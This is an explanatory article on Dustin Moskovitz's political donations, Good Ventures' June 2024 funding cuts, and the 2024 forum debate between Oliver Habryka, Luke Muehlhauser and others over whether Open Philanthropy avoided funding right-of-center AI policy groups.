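# Dustin Moskovitz's Democratic donations and Open Philanthropy's funding of right-of-center AI policy groups

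## The donor, the adviser and the June 2024 funding cuts

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, is one of the largest individual donors to the US Democratic Party. Open Philanthropy researches and recommends charitable grants, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main source of the money it directs to work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Starting in 2024, critics led by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, argued that Moskovitz's ties to the party kept this money from right-of-center AI policy groups.

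The best-documented limit on such grants comes from Open Philanthropy's staff, not from Moskovitz. In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team there handled AI governance and policy, wrote that the couple's foundation did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He posted this as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, on the EA Forum, the main public discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources.

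### Who recommends and who pays

Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in San Francisco in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. It has no full-time staff and relies on the research of Open Philanthropy and of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for cost-effective global health programs. In 2023 Good Ventures paid $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, including $155 million for GiveWell's choices. It paid only about $4 million in other areas that interested the foundation.

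Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For the change, InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles donors and advocacy groups, cites the organization's post of 18 November. Nearly all of the dispute took place under the old name.

A typical grant goes through five stages, by the account in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*:

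1. A staff member, the investigator, finds a possible grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues.
2. If they agree that it looks worthwhile, the investigator studies the planned work, the case for its impact and the budget. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time.
3. The investigator sends a fuller write-up to a manager and to senior leadership, who decide, often within a week or two, whether to recommend the grant. The organization calls this conditional approval.
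4. Staff formally recommend the grant to a body that holds money. That may be Good Ventures, an outside institution such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or a public charity within Open Philanthropy's own group. The paying body runs legal checks, makes the final decision and sends the funds.
5. The investigator follows the grantee's progress, commonly with a check-in every six months.

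More than 99.5% of the grants that clear the third stage are funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked for a cancellation or a delay. This rate could mean that the donor approves whatever staff recommend, but it is equally consistent with staff already knowing the donor's preferences. An investigator who expects Good Ventures to decline a certain kind of grant has good reason to stop before the write-up, or to prepare it for another funder, which leaves no refusal on record. Any effect of the donor's politics is therefore unlikely to appear among rejected recommendations and would mostly be found in the grants that staff never proposed.

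The donor and the adviser are not at arm's length either. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs two four-member boards, and Moskovitz sits on both. One is the board of the company whose staff investigate grants, and the other is the board of its sister research nonprofit.

This makes the common phrase "Open Philanthropy funds X" ambiguous. Habryka proposed dropping it in his November 2024 exchange with Muehlhauser, who agreed and said that his team was already changing its usage. According to Habryka, the phrase did little harm for years, because it meant that Open Philanthropy had referred a grant to Good Ventures, which almost never refused. Once the foundation began to rule out whole areas, saying that Open Philanthropy did not fund a group could mean either that its staff thought the group's work was weak or that they rated it highly but knew their largest donor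 would not pay. Rejected applicants have trouble telling which reason applied to them.

In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's leadership wrote that funders other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the money the organization raised or directed in 2024, and that it was "increasingly incorrect" to think of the organization as one unified funder. Its public grants database generally omits this money, so a conservative policy group could receive a grant from one of these funders on Open Philanthropy's advice without appearing there.

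Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much the outside money mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka then narrowed the claim to money that would not have moved without Open Philanthropy's advice, offered to bet on a share above 90%, and conceded that the share in AI policy might be substantially lower. The 15% figure, published the following year, seems to support Muehlhauser. But it covers very different causes, including a pooled fund against lead poisoning that raised $104 million to spend over four years, and it doesn't give a separate number for AI policy, which is the relevant one here.

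### Moskovitz's political donations

Moskovitz makes his election donations separately, as an individual. Most of the money goes to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

In September 2016 Moskovitz and Tuna pledged $20 million to groups working to elect Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. Fortune (2016) cited a CNN report that the pledge would make him the third-biggest donor of that election cycle. The couple eventually spent more than $24 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020).

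Moskovitz's total for the 2020 cycle is less certain. He gave more than $20 million to the Democratic super PAC Future Forward, according to The Markup's *Big Tech's Year of Big Political Spending* (2020). A week after the vote, Inside Philanthropy estimated that the couple had spent roughly as much in the last few months of the campaign as in the whole 2016 cycle. Both figures are best read as minimums, since the first covers only one recipient and the second predates the committees' post-election filings. Some later accounts put his 2020 giving above $50 million. That is plausible, because the donor-tracking site LittleSis lists $46.9 million in total from him to Future Forward, but it doesn't break the amount down by cycle, and such sites are less reliable than the filings themselves.

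Meyers's *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, published by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles federal campaign finance data, reports that Moskovitz gave $51 million for 2024. He was the second-largest donor on the Democratic side, behind Michael Bloomberg, who gave $64 million. He ranked ninth among all donors, with a more exact total of $50.7 million in Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025). The seven largest donors all backed Republicans, and Elon Musk alone gave more than $291 million.

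Brice and Rapp (2024), in *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted*, examined Federal Election Commission records from 2020 to 20 September 2024. They found that Moskovitz and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had each given more than $55 million to Democrats, the most of any of the technology figures they charted. Their period overlaps with those of the other counts, so the totals cannot be added together, and it ends more than six weeks before the 2024 election. They counted only donations made by individuals, which excludes any money given through companies or through nonprofits that keep their donors secret.

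None of these sums was a grant from Good Ventures. The records behind ProPublica's *Itemized Receipts for Filing 1131841* list a $1 million contribution of 2 November 2016 under Moskovitz's own name, with the code for an individual donor and Asana as his employer. US tax law forbids charitable foundations from supporting or opposing candidates for office. Open Philanthropy's group also includes an "action fund", whose tax status as a social welfare organization gives it more freedom to lobby.

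Foundations are barred from campaigning, but they may pay for policy research and education, and the ban does not require them to divide that money evenly between left and right. The same couple decides on both the political donations and the foundation's grants, and Inside Philanthropy observed that very wealthy donors often use the two together. Habryka alleged that Moskovitz, being so active in the Democratic Party, would not want his foundation associated with groups close to the Republicans. He never accused Good Ventures of paying for campaigns.

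### The announcement of June 2024

The argument over Good Ventures' preferences became public in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced in a short notice that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes". Together, these made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not close any whole program, and it expected its giving in existing areas to keep growing. By default, it would not take up new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees who were immediately affected.

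Good Ventures said it was making the cuts because it had expanded quickly, each new cause took up its leaders' time and energy, and working across so many had "stretched us too thin". It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, on which its leaders felt "more bought in". It wrote that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work, that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and that it hoped other donors would fund some of them. It also stated that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

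Five percent of the 2023 figure of $575 million is a little under $29 million a year. That is a small cut for the foundation, but a cut of that size can remove most of the income of a small field with one large funder. For example, a staff member at the research group Rethink Priorities, answering the Forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, explained that two of the abandoned areas, farmed invertebrates and wild animals, had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. Another funder took over support for the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

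Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, shared the notice on the EA Forum on 14 June. His post, *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger 2024), quoted its main points and added his own view of the consequences. He apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to foresee it. He wrote that his staff would now apply a higher bar to any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", meaning the attention and energy of the people behind the foundation. This change reached beyond the areas Good Ventures was exiting, because a grant in an area it still supported could be rejected for taking up too much of the donors' bandwidth.

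Berger also acknowledged that such heavy reliance on one funder was "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI. He wanted to address this by bringing in more donors. Open Philanthropy had long planned to advise other philanthropists once Good Ventures neared its spending targets, and would now start sooner.

One reader asked Berger whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective under the new arrangement. Berger answered that individual staff had never been free to decide alone, and that he and they would now face somewhat more constraints. He added that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy in weighing the costs and benefits of the change. Habryka predicted that many staff would report being unable to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but left open whether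 the shift was "huge", Habryka's word. Moskovitz also gave his own reasons at length in the discussion.

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a full list of the areas it was leaving. Berger gave one example of a possible new area that the foundation would not fund: research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Forum users who asked for the rest relied on what grantees had heard and identified wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and, less certainly, gene editing.

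Neither the notice nor Berger's post mentioned right-of-center policy work. When Muehlhauser disclosed the limit on such work five months later, he wrote only that Good Ventures had indicated it "some time ago", so the limit may have been part of the June cuts or come at another time.

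## What Moskovitz told the EA Forum in June 2024

Moskovitz spent hours in the comments on Berger's post answering people who disliked the cuts. He later deleted his account, so his comments now appear on the Forum under "anonymous". The hosts of the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* warned that other people in the thread have the same label. A saved copy of Moskovitz's profile page lists ten of the comments under his name, including those on political retribution, on paying for other people's platforms and on rationalist norms. Readers can trace the rest to him from the replies, in which people name him, quote him or mention "your and Cari's reputation".

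### Costs other than money

Good Ventures had cited its leaders' limited time and energy in its notice. Moskovitz also listed attention, stress and political influence, and described all of these, along with energy, as "more finite than capital". He wrote that money had felt almost infinite while the foundation was expanding, and that they had assumed everything else was too. He spent some energy on nearly every cause Good Ventures supported, and found this harder when he wasn't convinced of the cause.

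Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example. After thinking about it for a long time, he still doubted that it deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing, and he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much". He preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects take over. This helps explain why Good Ventures dropped areas that cost it so little, because a small program can take up as much of a donor's attention as a large one.

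Moskovitz's concern about funding research into digital minds was partly for the wider movement. He worried that the funding would encourage people to think AI safety is about machines becoming conscious, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He later added that he had not meant to argue against the research and that he did include digital minds in his moral concern. The field was cheap to support, and he hoped for a funder who would also explain it to the public.

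Moskovitz listed "political influence" without explaining it. He later gave "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as another example of a non-monetary cost. He described that work as a stressful side job that he had hoped would not recur and that was arguably not part of effective altruism. He didn't say whose retribution he feared, but he presumably meant Republicans, given where the couple's donations went.

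These two remarks were the closest he came to party politics in the thread. They suggest only that his campaign work and his foundation's grants drew on the same limited energy and influence, so one could affect the other. A grant to a conservative group might have hurt his standing with Democratic allies, but a grant for shrimp welfare might have hurt his standing too. He gave the retribution example as a consequence he accepted because he believed in the work, not as a reason for rejecting a grant. He didn't state a rule against conservative grantees in either remark. The source for such a limit is Muehlhauser's post as lukeprog, five months later.

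Moskovitz was also not answering a charge of partisanship. The closest Habryka came to making one in this thread was to complain that funders should not judge AI work by one actor's "specific models about political capital and political priorities". Habryka made his explicit claim about the Democratic Party later.

### Responsibility for grantees

Moskovitz said that he cared about his own responsibility as well as his reputation, and that it mattered to him where the money came from. He no longer wanted to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and discover that he had paid for the platform. He did not name the person. Habryka replied that a properly working platform almost always hosts people its creators despise, and that neglecting such platforms has consequences too. Moskovitz answered that he had long assumed he would not live up to Habryka's values and was "only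 trying to get back into integrity with my own."

One reader suggested that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to an independent organization and let it choose the grants, so that nobody could hold the donors responsible. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself and that his team had correctly told him it was naive. He wrote that the world would hold the couple responsible for every grant that resulted from their decisions.

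He illustrated this with Chesa Boudin, the progressive district attorney of San Francisco whom voters removed from office in 2022. Many people in the city believed the couple supported Boudin and disliked them for it. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin or in the recall. The only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. The couple issued a statement to clear this up, but it barely helped. The example suggests that Moskovitz worried about being blamed for ties to the left as well as to conservatives.

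Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect the couple's reputation. But he thought it would have given the field a second, independent source of money, which Moskovitz said he wanted, and he thought reputation was a poor altruistic reason to reject it. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if other donors did not appear.

Habryka also asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy decide whether the work around LessWrong reduced the risks of AI, or to evaluate it himself if he had time. Moskovitz answered that time was the problem. He couldn't know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust its work by default. He had first tried to remove only the troublesome grants, but he couldn't reliably predict which ones he would regret when they were made. He added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."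 Good Ventures kept taking Open Philanthropy's advice on most of its giving, so he probably distrusted its judgment about the areas and communities he was leaving more than its work as a whole.

The community Moskovitz most wanted to leave was the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong that overlaps with effective altruism and AI safety. Many rationalists practice decoupling, which means judging an idea apart from the other views or the reputation of the person who holds it. Moskovitz agreed in principle with following arguments wherever they lead, but he disliked how rationalists did it. Over time it came to look to him like "a kind of purity test", in which the most fringe people were welcome as long as they held one view that was both contrarian and true. He said that if rationalists wanted a free hand with money, they should find funders who believed in this approach more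 sincerely than he did.

Habryka called this a poor description. He replied that rationalists do not dismiss a person's work on one topic because of a shunned opinion on another, but are very selective about whom they respect. Another user, Nathan Young, thought LessWrong and the EA Forum were about equally edgy, and neither very much so. He guessed that Moskovitz might be thinking of Richard Hanania, a political writer associated with the right, and the Manifest conference. Manifest had recently taken place at a venue run by Habryka's organization, and critics objected to the racist views of some people there. Young argued that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one.

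Moskovitz did not say whether the guess was right. He answered that rationalists were the ones who made room for such people, even in spaces where they were guests. He could not choose the norms of effective altruism, he wrote, "but I can control whether I fuel it." Of everything he wrote in the thread, this exchange has the most bearing on right-coded people, those whom others associate with the political right. But refusing to fund a platform for someone he loathed is different from refusing to fund conservative policy research. Because he gave no names, outsiders could not tell how far the refusal extended.

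### Other donors

Moskovitz wrote several times that he wanted other people to fund what he would not. More donors would share the work of making and defending decisions, as well as the expense. He had thought this was beginning when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, became a second large source of money for effective altruism. After FTX collapsed, he became "quite fixated" on the lack of other funders. He accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the movement had lost.

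Habryka had worked for years on projects meant to bring in more donors, including Lightspeed Grants, a program through which new funders could give money away. He complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and discouraged him from doing it. He conceded that it was not crazy for its staff to think that Jaan Tallinn, the donor already involved, was better placed to fund it. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded Habryka.

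They also disagreed about whether new donors should work through Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz argued that his apparent power over it came from the absence of other funders, not from formal control, and said he would be happy to leave its board. Habryka thought that staff would keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation whoever supplied the money. He wrote that if a donor arrived with more than about $200 million, some staff should leave and set up a separate organization. Berger told another skeptic, who wrote under a pseudonym, that Open Philanthropy was already open to supporting the abandoned areas with someone else's money. But the skeptic was fairly confident that staff had heard internally that they no longer did this work, with no suggestion that they look for another funder.

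Another commenter doubted that the movement could have both more funders and better public relations, because new funders might be less careful than Good Ventures about grants that reflect badly on everyone else. In his reply, Moskovitz claimed only that spreading the risks across funders would reduce some of them, some of the time.

### The argument over a blacklist

Much of the confusion about Moskovitz's motives goes back to one reply he made to Habryka. Habryka had guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism and that the couple did not think the abandoned areas were valuable. He had also guessed that they held strong opinions about anything that could hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them more problems. Moskovitz rejected the first guess because he thought all the areas were valuable in expectation. He called the second "basically right"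 and added that the problems affected the movement as well.

Many readers took this as an admission that the cuts were about public relations. Moskovitz then added a note to the comment withdrawing his agreement, because readers had misunderstood what he thought he was affirming. He said he had read the words after "or" as widening the point beyond reputation, and had welcomed that. He complained that people kept projecting "PR risk" onto everything he wrote, and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Habryka said that he too had meant more than public relations. One commenter replied that readers had misunderstood in good faith, because Moskovitz's short comments allowed several interpretations. The withdrawn sentence is weak evidence that reputation was his main motive, but the Boudin story is enough to show that he considered reputational harm.

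Habryka mainly objected to how Good Ventures carried out the cuts. The foundation had described them as a retreat to fewer causes. Based on an email he had received and what he had heard from others, Habryka thought they were closer to "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared the foundation's aims. His own organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, apparently could no longer get a grant, even though it worked on AI safety, a cause Good Ventures still supported. He wanted funders to judge such groups by whether their predictions came true, whether their thinking was consistent and what they had achieved.

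Moskovitz at first took this as an accusation of lying, which Habryka said he had not intended. Moskovitz then largely conceded the description, without adopting the word "blacklist". He wrote that he had needed "broad strokes" to get rid of enough of the areas that were causing trouble, and that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if supporting it did more good than harm on average. Habryka found this summary reasonable and thought that Berger's post should have been clearer about it. By the end of the exchange, neither man disputed that Good Ventures had excluded some groups because of the community they belonged to, in addition to the topics they worked on.

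Habryka expected the policy to deter honest inquiry. He argued that people who think carefully about hard problems will sometimes reach conclusions that others find strange or shameful, and that they will stop if they can lose funding for it. His example was researchers who studied digital minds because they expected the answers to affect how people should control AI systems. He also believed that such strange questions had attracted other large donors, including Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Moskovitz found that counterintuitive, and suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how unattractive these ideas were to people he might want to win over. Habryka agreed that some update was appropriate.

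Moskovitz deferred to Habryka's knowledge of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt and accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect on them. He wrote that he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it. Neither man was talking about conservative groups, but Moskovitz did not limit his concession to particular kinds of grant.

Habryka also thought Moskovitz was taking on an unnecessary burden. He argued that billionaires buy yachts without having to justify them, so a donor could make grants without defending each one. Moskovitz's experience with the Boudin grant counts against this, at least for grants that touch on politics.

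Habryka went further in another comment, where he wrote that he considered the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures "quite bad for the world" and expected most readers to disagree. One user pointed out that he had explained in the thread why the grants might be less good than they could be, but not why they were harmful.

### How the Forum responded

Several commenters thanked Moskovitz for the money he had given and for answering at length. One joked that the other 8.1 billion people on the planet had all given less to the commenter's favorite causes than Moskovitz had. Others asked critics to be gentler, and one user retracted a comment, calling it unkind.

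Another commenter sympathized with the donors, thinking it healthy for people to fund only what they wholeheartedly believed in. The commenter hoped the best of the abandoned projects would find donors who believed in them more, but complained that Open Philanthropy's public statements had come to seem carefully crafted to look good or be defensible while remaining true. Moskovitz's own replies, in the commenter's view, were straightforward and helpful.

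One user observed that most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned work Good Ventures still funded, such as AI risk, and hardly any had concerned the areas it had cut, which made the cuts an odd way to avoid bad press. Moskovitz, who expected plenty of negative attention to continue, replied that he came from the "less is less" school of public relations.

Moskovitz would not explain individual decisions because any further detail gave people something more to attack. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. He later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who argued with him in the comments and in private messages about where the boundaries lay. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* guessed that Moskovitz had been deliberately vague because he was tired of criticism, and faulted Habryka for turning debates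 about what is right into questions about whether his opponents cared too much about reputation.

Moskovitz eventually wrote that he felt "incapable of being heard correctly" and that speaking up had probably been a mistake. He apologized for his frustration. When he left the Forum, some users wondered whether Good Ventures would now give less to effective altruist causes. In *Evan Gaensbauer's Shortform*, Gaensbauer thought many of them were overestimating the connection, because other wealthy donors had always avoided the Forum yet kept steady relationships with the movement. He expected the grants made over the rest of the year to be a better guide.

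## The charge of partisan funding and the replies to it

Habryka made the charge explicitly in a LessWrong comment, written after the June cuts and no later than 6 November 2024, when another user copied it to the EA Forum. As far as he could tell from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He thought this was because Moskovitz "is very active in the democratic party" and did not want to be affiliated with anything right-coded, not because of conflicts of interest. He warned at the start that he was speculating about people with an interest in keeping their reasons deniable. He was confident of the broad trends, but thought he was more likely than usual to have some things wrong.

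### How the funding would polarize AI policy

The harm Habryka described came mostly through groups that already had funding. A group that engaged with people on the right might lose all its money, so he was confident that groups would avoid doing so. He expected this incentive, backed by billions of dollars, to polarize AI policy work. He also thought Open Philanthropy could say very little about what it would not fund, because saying so might make people annoyed with Moskovitz, and that this left grantees to guess.

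Even a narrow restriction could discourage work that Good Ventures would happily have paid for, because a group that depends on one donor and can't find out the donor's limits has reason to stay well inside them. But a public warning that a group may lose everything through any contact with the right could have the same effect, if the warning is exaggerated and groups believe it.

When a reader asked Habryka for examples, he answered that he knew of no public ones and felt uncomfortable disclosing what he had heard about particular organizations, but he offered to look for details he could share. He had more support for his related claim about a blacklist, which he said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him. But the cases he named there were his own organization, the summer programs SPARC and ESPR, and rationalist and AI safety groups in the Czech Republic, none of which is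 a conservative policy group.

Another reader brought up the Horizon fellowship, which Open Philanthropy supported and which deliberately places fellows in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. Habryka agreed that explicitly bipartisan work could get money and that groups did not have to be affiliated with the left. He also thought many of the staff would hate to see the issue polarize and would love to fund more organizations on the right, but that Moskovitz's constraints mostly prevented them from doing so. He guessed that Horizon's funding could be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the program, but not if the fellow became a prominent Democrat. He gave no example of this happening.

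These concessions narrow the charge a good deal. Habryka had originally written that a group might lose everything by engaging with the right, but Horizon worked with Republicans and still had its funding. The remaining charge concerns organizations that are themselves on the right, and a double standard if a bipartisan group comes to be associated with one party.

One commenter who shared Habryka's disappointment thought that even many of the bipartisan projects leaned left. The commenter suggested asking what percentage of a project's staff is Republican, since a team with few Republican contacts may call its work bipartisan without real interest in Republican ideas. The commenter offered this as a rule of thumb and accepted that some mostly Democratic teams are genuinely bipartisan.

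### Robinson's denial

Austin, one of the people behind the Manifest conference, copied Habryka's comment to the Forum. He posted it in reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, where Tremlett (2024) had asked organizations to describe how the June cuts had affected them. Austin added that, as he understood it, Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz disliked the rationalist brand because it attracted right-coded people.

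On 7 November Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, quoted the line about policy work and replied only, "This is false." Austin said that was good to know, assumed Habryka had been exaggerating, and asked for examples of right-of-center policy work that Open Philanthropy had funded. Max Nadeau gave the example of Civita, a Norwegian think tank that discussed foreign aid with conservative lawmakers.

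Habryka objected to both replies on 8 November. He argued that a Norwegian think tank was irrelevant because the cause was polarization in US politics and "right of center" means something different in Norway. He asked Robinson for evidence, or at least some indication of how Robinson knew, since Habryka had explained his own reasons at length and felt he was being contradicted on authority alone. He wrote that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy seemed to agree that it was very hesitant to fund anything right-coded, and that Moskovitz had made "relatively concrete statements" to this effect. He did not quote any, and Moskovitz's June remarks about politics fall well short of stating such a rule.

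Habryka then drafted the answer he thought Robinson could honestly have given. In it, Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political organizations but would overcome that hesitation for projects that looked good enough, so calling it a hard line was too strong. The two men may have disagreed less than it seemed, because Robinson had denied only Habryka's original sentence, which a single counterexample would refute. His denial also concerned what Open Philanthropy wanted and did not address what Good Ventures would pay for.

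In February 2026, more than a year after the exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained under Tremlett's question that six users had marked Robinson's comment as helpful when it contained only an authority figure's reassurance. Austin, one of the six, explained that he had wanted to thank Robinson for engaging at all and still wished someone would elaborate.

Habryka also quickly checked the grants themselves. He gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asked whether any went to a right-of-center think tank or political organization in the United States. The model found none. Jeff Kaufman, another Forum user, suspected that it simply wasn't classifying the grants as political, and asked what the same check would find for left-of-center grants. When Habryka tried this, the model classified 11 of 151 grants as left-of-center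 policy work. They came to about $6.4 million, or 4% of the money.

Kaufman doubted several of the choices. He didn't think the campaign for more housing construction belonged clearly to either side, and the model seemed to classify animal advocacy and global health as inherently left-wing. Habryka was also unimpressed with the answer and suggested looking more closely at the AI grants. The 11 grants concerned housing, foreign aid, economic development, and animal and food policy, and none was an AI grant, so the model had found no partisan AI policy work in either direction. It also could not find grants from donors whom the public database leaves out. Habryka conceded that even if he was wrong, one would not expect many counterexamples less than a year after the change.

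### Disagreement over the motive

One LessWrong commenter, an early AI safety researcher who now worked at a lab or in government, defended the alleged policy. The commenter thought it reasonable to give up many of Open Philanthropy's safety grants in return for more political influence, because the 2024 election seemed extremely important for AI safety and the commenter believed Open Philanthropy was right about which candidates were better. Independent safety funding also seemed less important to the commenter than before, because most useful research now required working directly with advanced models and took place at AI companies.

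Another user replied that research being concentrated in companies is no reason for funders to leave it there. Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy would have much effect on who won general elections and considered its policy work harmful in any case. He also argued that the harm went beyond lost grants, because when a funder avoids everything associated with one party and is deceptive about it, people get a false picture of the field and have less reason to trust each other.

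A commenter on the Forum disputed that conservatism had anything to do with it, since Open Philanthropy had funded groups on or near the American right in other fields. The commenter thought the problem was that the rationalist community attracted people with racist views, such as "human biodiversity", a label for claims about innate differences between races. Yarrow Bouchard made a similar guess on 3 May 2025, in a comment on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. Bouchard, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz objected to racism mainly on moral grounds and only secondarily because of reputation. This fits Moskovitz's complaint in June that rationalists make room for people with such views, and it may well explain why some rationalist groups were excluded. It does not explain as well the limit on policy advocacy, which Muehlhauser confirmed separately.

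David Mathers, another Forum user, asked Habryka on 28 November which right-coded projects he wanted Open Philanthropy to fund, but got no answer in the thread. Mathers saw nothing wrong with Good Ventures refusing right-wing ideas that it honestly considered bad. He thought it would be "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz turned down work he had no objection to because funding it might reduce his influence among Democrats. Mathers leaned toward this second explanation, partly because he doubted that anyone was asking Open Philanthropy to fund the most objectionable ideas. Habryka's original charge is also consistent with that explanation, but nobody produced a statement from Moskovitz that would settle the matter.

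### Muehlhauser's clarification

Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog on 14 November, a week after Robinson's denial, to correct what he called a growing number of misconceptions about his organization's work on catastrophic risks. He wrote that reducing these risks through public policy was "not an inherently liberal or conservative goal" and that almost all the US work his organization funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But he said that most people in AI policy, regardless of who funded them, were personally left of center and had more left-of-center contacts. He therefore considered work that engaged conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, and his team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to "several funders".

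He did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. Jason, a Forum user, noticed this within hours. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy could recommend such work to Good Ventures, he would be surprised that such a careful post didn't mention it.

Jason did not blame Good Ventures for declining, and thought people should generally not criticize donors for refusing to fund things that conflict with their values. But he argued that when a whole field depends on one funder, that funder should be fairly open about what it refuses, so that others can adjust. Someone who thinks a neglected area is important might do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating to it than by working in it, and anyone about to start work in the area needs to know beforehand if the "800-pound gorilla funder" will not pay.

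Muehlhauser's reply on 19 November disclosed Good Ventures' limit on "some kinds" of right-of-center advocacy. He said the boundaries were "somewhat fuzzy" and far from an aversion to anything even slightly right of center, and he thought they might shift. He also said Open Philanthropy kept recommending right-of-center work to other donors. In a separate reply to Habryka, he added that Good Ventures directly funded plenty of work that engaged with the right. He expected Horizon fellows and other grantees to do more of it now that Republicans were about to control the presidency and both houses of Congress.

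This reply confirms that the foundation had a political limit, which Robinson's three words didn't mention, but it also indicates that the limit was narrower than Habryka first said. It doesn't mention the Democratic Party or give any other reason for the limit. The word "advocacy" may also matter, because Good Ventures could have been more willing to fund right-of-center research than campaigning, but Muehlhauser didn't say so.

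Mathers asked the same day what the "some kinds" were. Muehlhauser, who had already told Habryka that he would rather not spend more time on the discussion, never answered. He returned to the page in January 2025 to list cases in which staff and grantees had criticized AI companies, but nobody there specified the excluded kinds. A founder reading the exchange could therefore learn that a limit existed, but not whether a particular proposal fell within it.

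Muehlhauser didn't think this should affect people's decisions much, because good proposals were scarcer than money. His team had searched for right-of-center funding opportunities for years and found only a few that met its standard for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. He estimated that millions of dollars, "maybe tens of millions", were available to fund more of them. He said anyone who wanted to start or expand a right-of-center group should do so and apply for funding.

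Habryka did not believe this. He thought Open Philanthropy had little contact with most of the people who could do good work in the area, partly because of earlier choices by it and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two projects that had eventually got funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and he thought its involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser asked him to send promising people to his team's open call for proposals, and guessed that in the unhelpful cases the team had thought the project was weak even after counting its right-of-center position in its favor.

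A shortage of good proposals is consistent with both accounts. Few conservatives may have been working on catastrophic AI risk, which seems likely enough given how the field began. The limit may also have caused the shortage, if potential founders expected the largest funder to turn them down. Muehlhauser's team had been searching for years, which counts somewhat against Habryka's account, since he dated the worst of the change to 2023 or later. Habryka also objected to the team's standard. He argued that Open Philanthropy's staff needed to stay on good terms with Good Ventures, so he expected their judgment to be least reliable on subjects where the foundation had strong opinions about reputation.

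Habryka also thought the original post had misled people. He was confident that most readers took it to mean Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants, and he was glad that he and Jason had pressed for a correction.

### How much other donors could replace

Any right-of-center work that Good Ventures would not fund had to rely on other donors. Muehlhauser had written that his organization advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. These donors declined most of its recommendations, but a recommended group often eventually got money from one of them. Habryka thought that so many refusals amounted to a large cut in funding and a strong incentive against working with the right. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently found money for such work.

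This was the background to their argument over Habryka's 95% estimate of Good Ventures' share. When Muehlhauser rejected the figure, he linked to a large pooled fund as a counterexample, apparently the one against lead poisoning. Habryka worked through the numbers:

1. Good Ventures had put in about 20% of the pool, by his estimate. The other donors' share came to roughly $20 million a year over four years.
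2. He gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for that money, because other people had also helped to raise it. This left about $10 million a year.
3. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. To bring the outside share above 5%, Open Philanthropy would need about three such projects every year, and Habryka did not think they existed.

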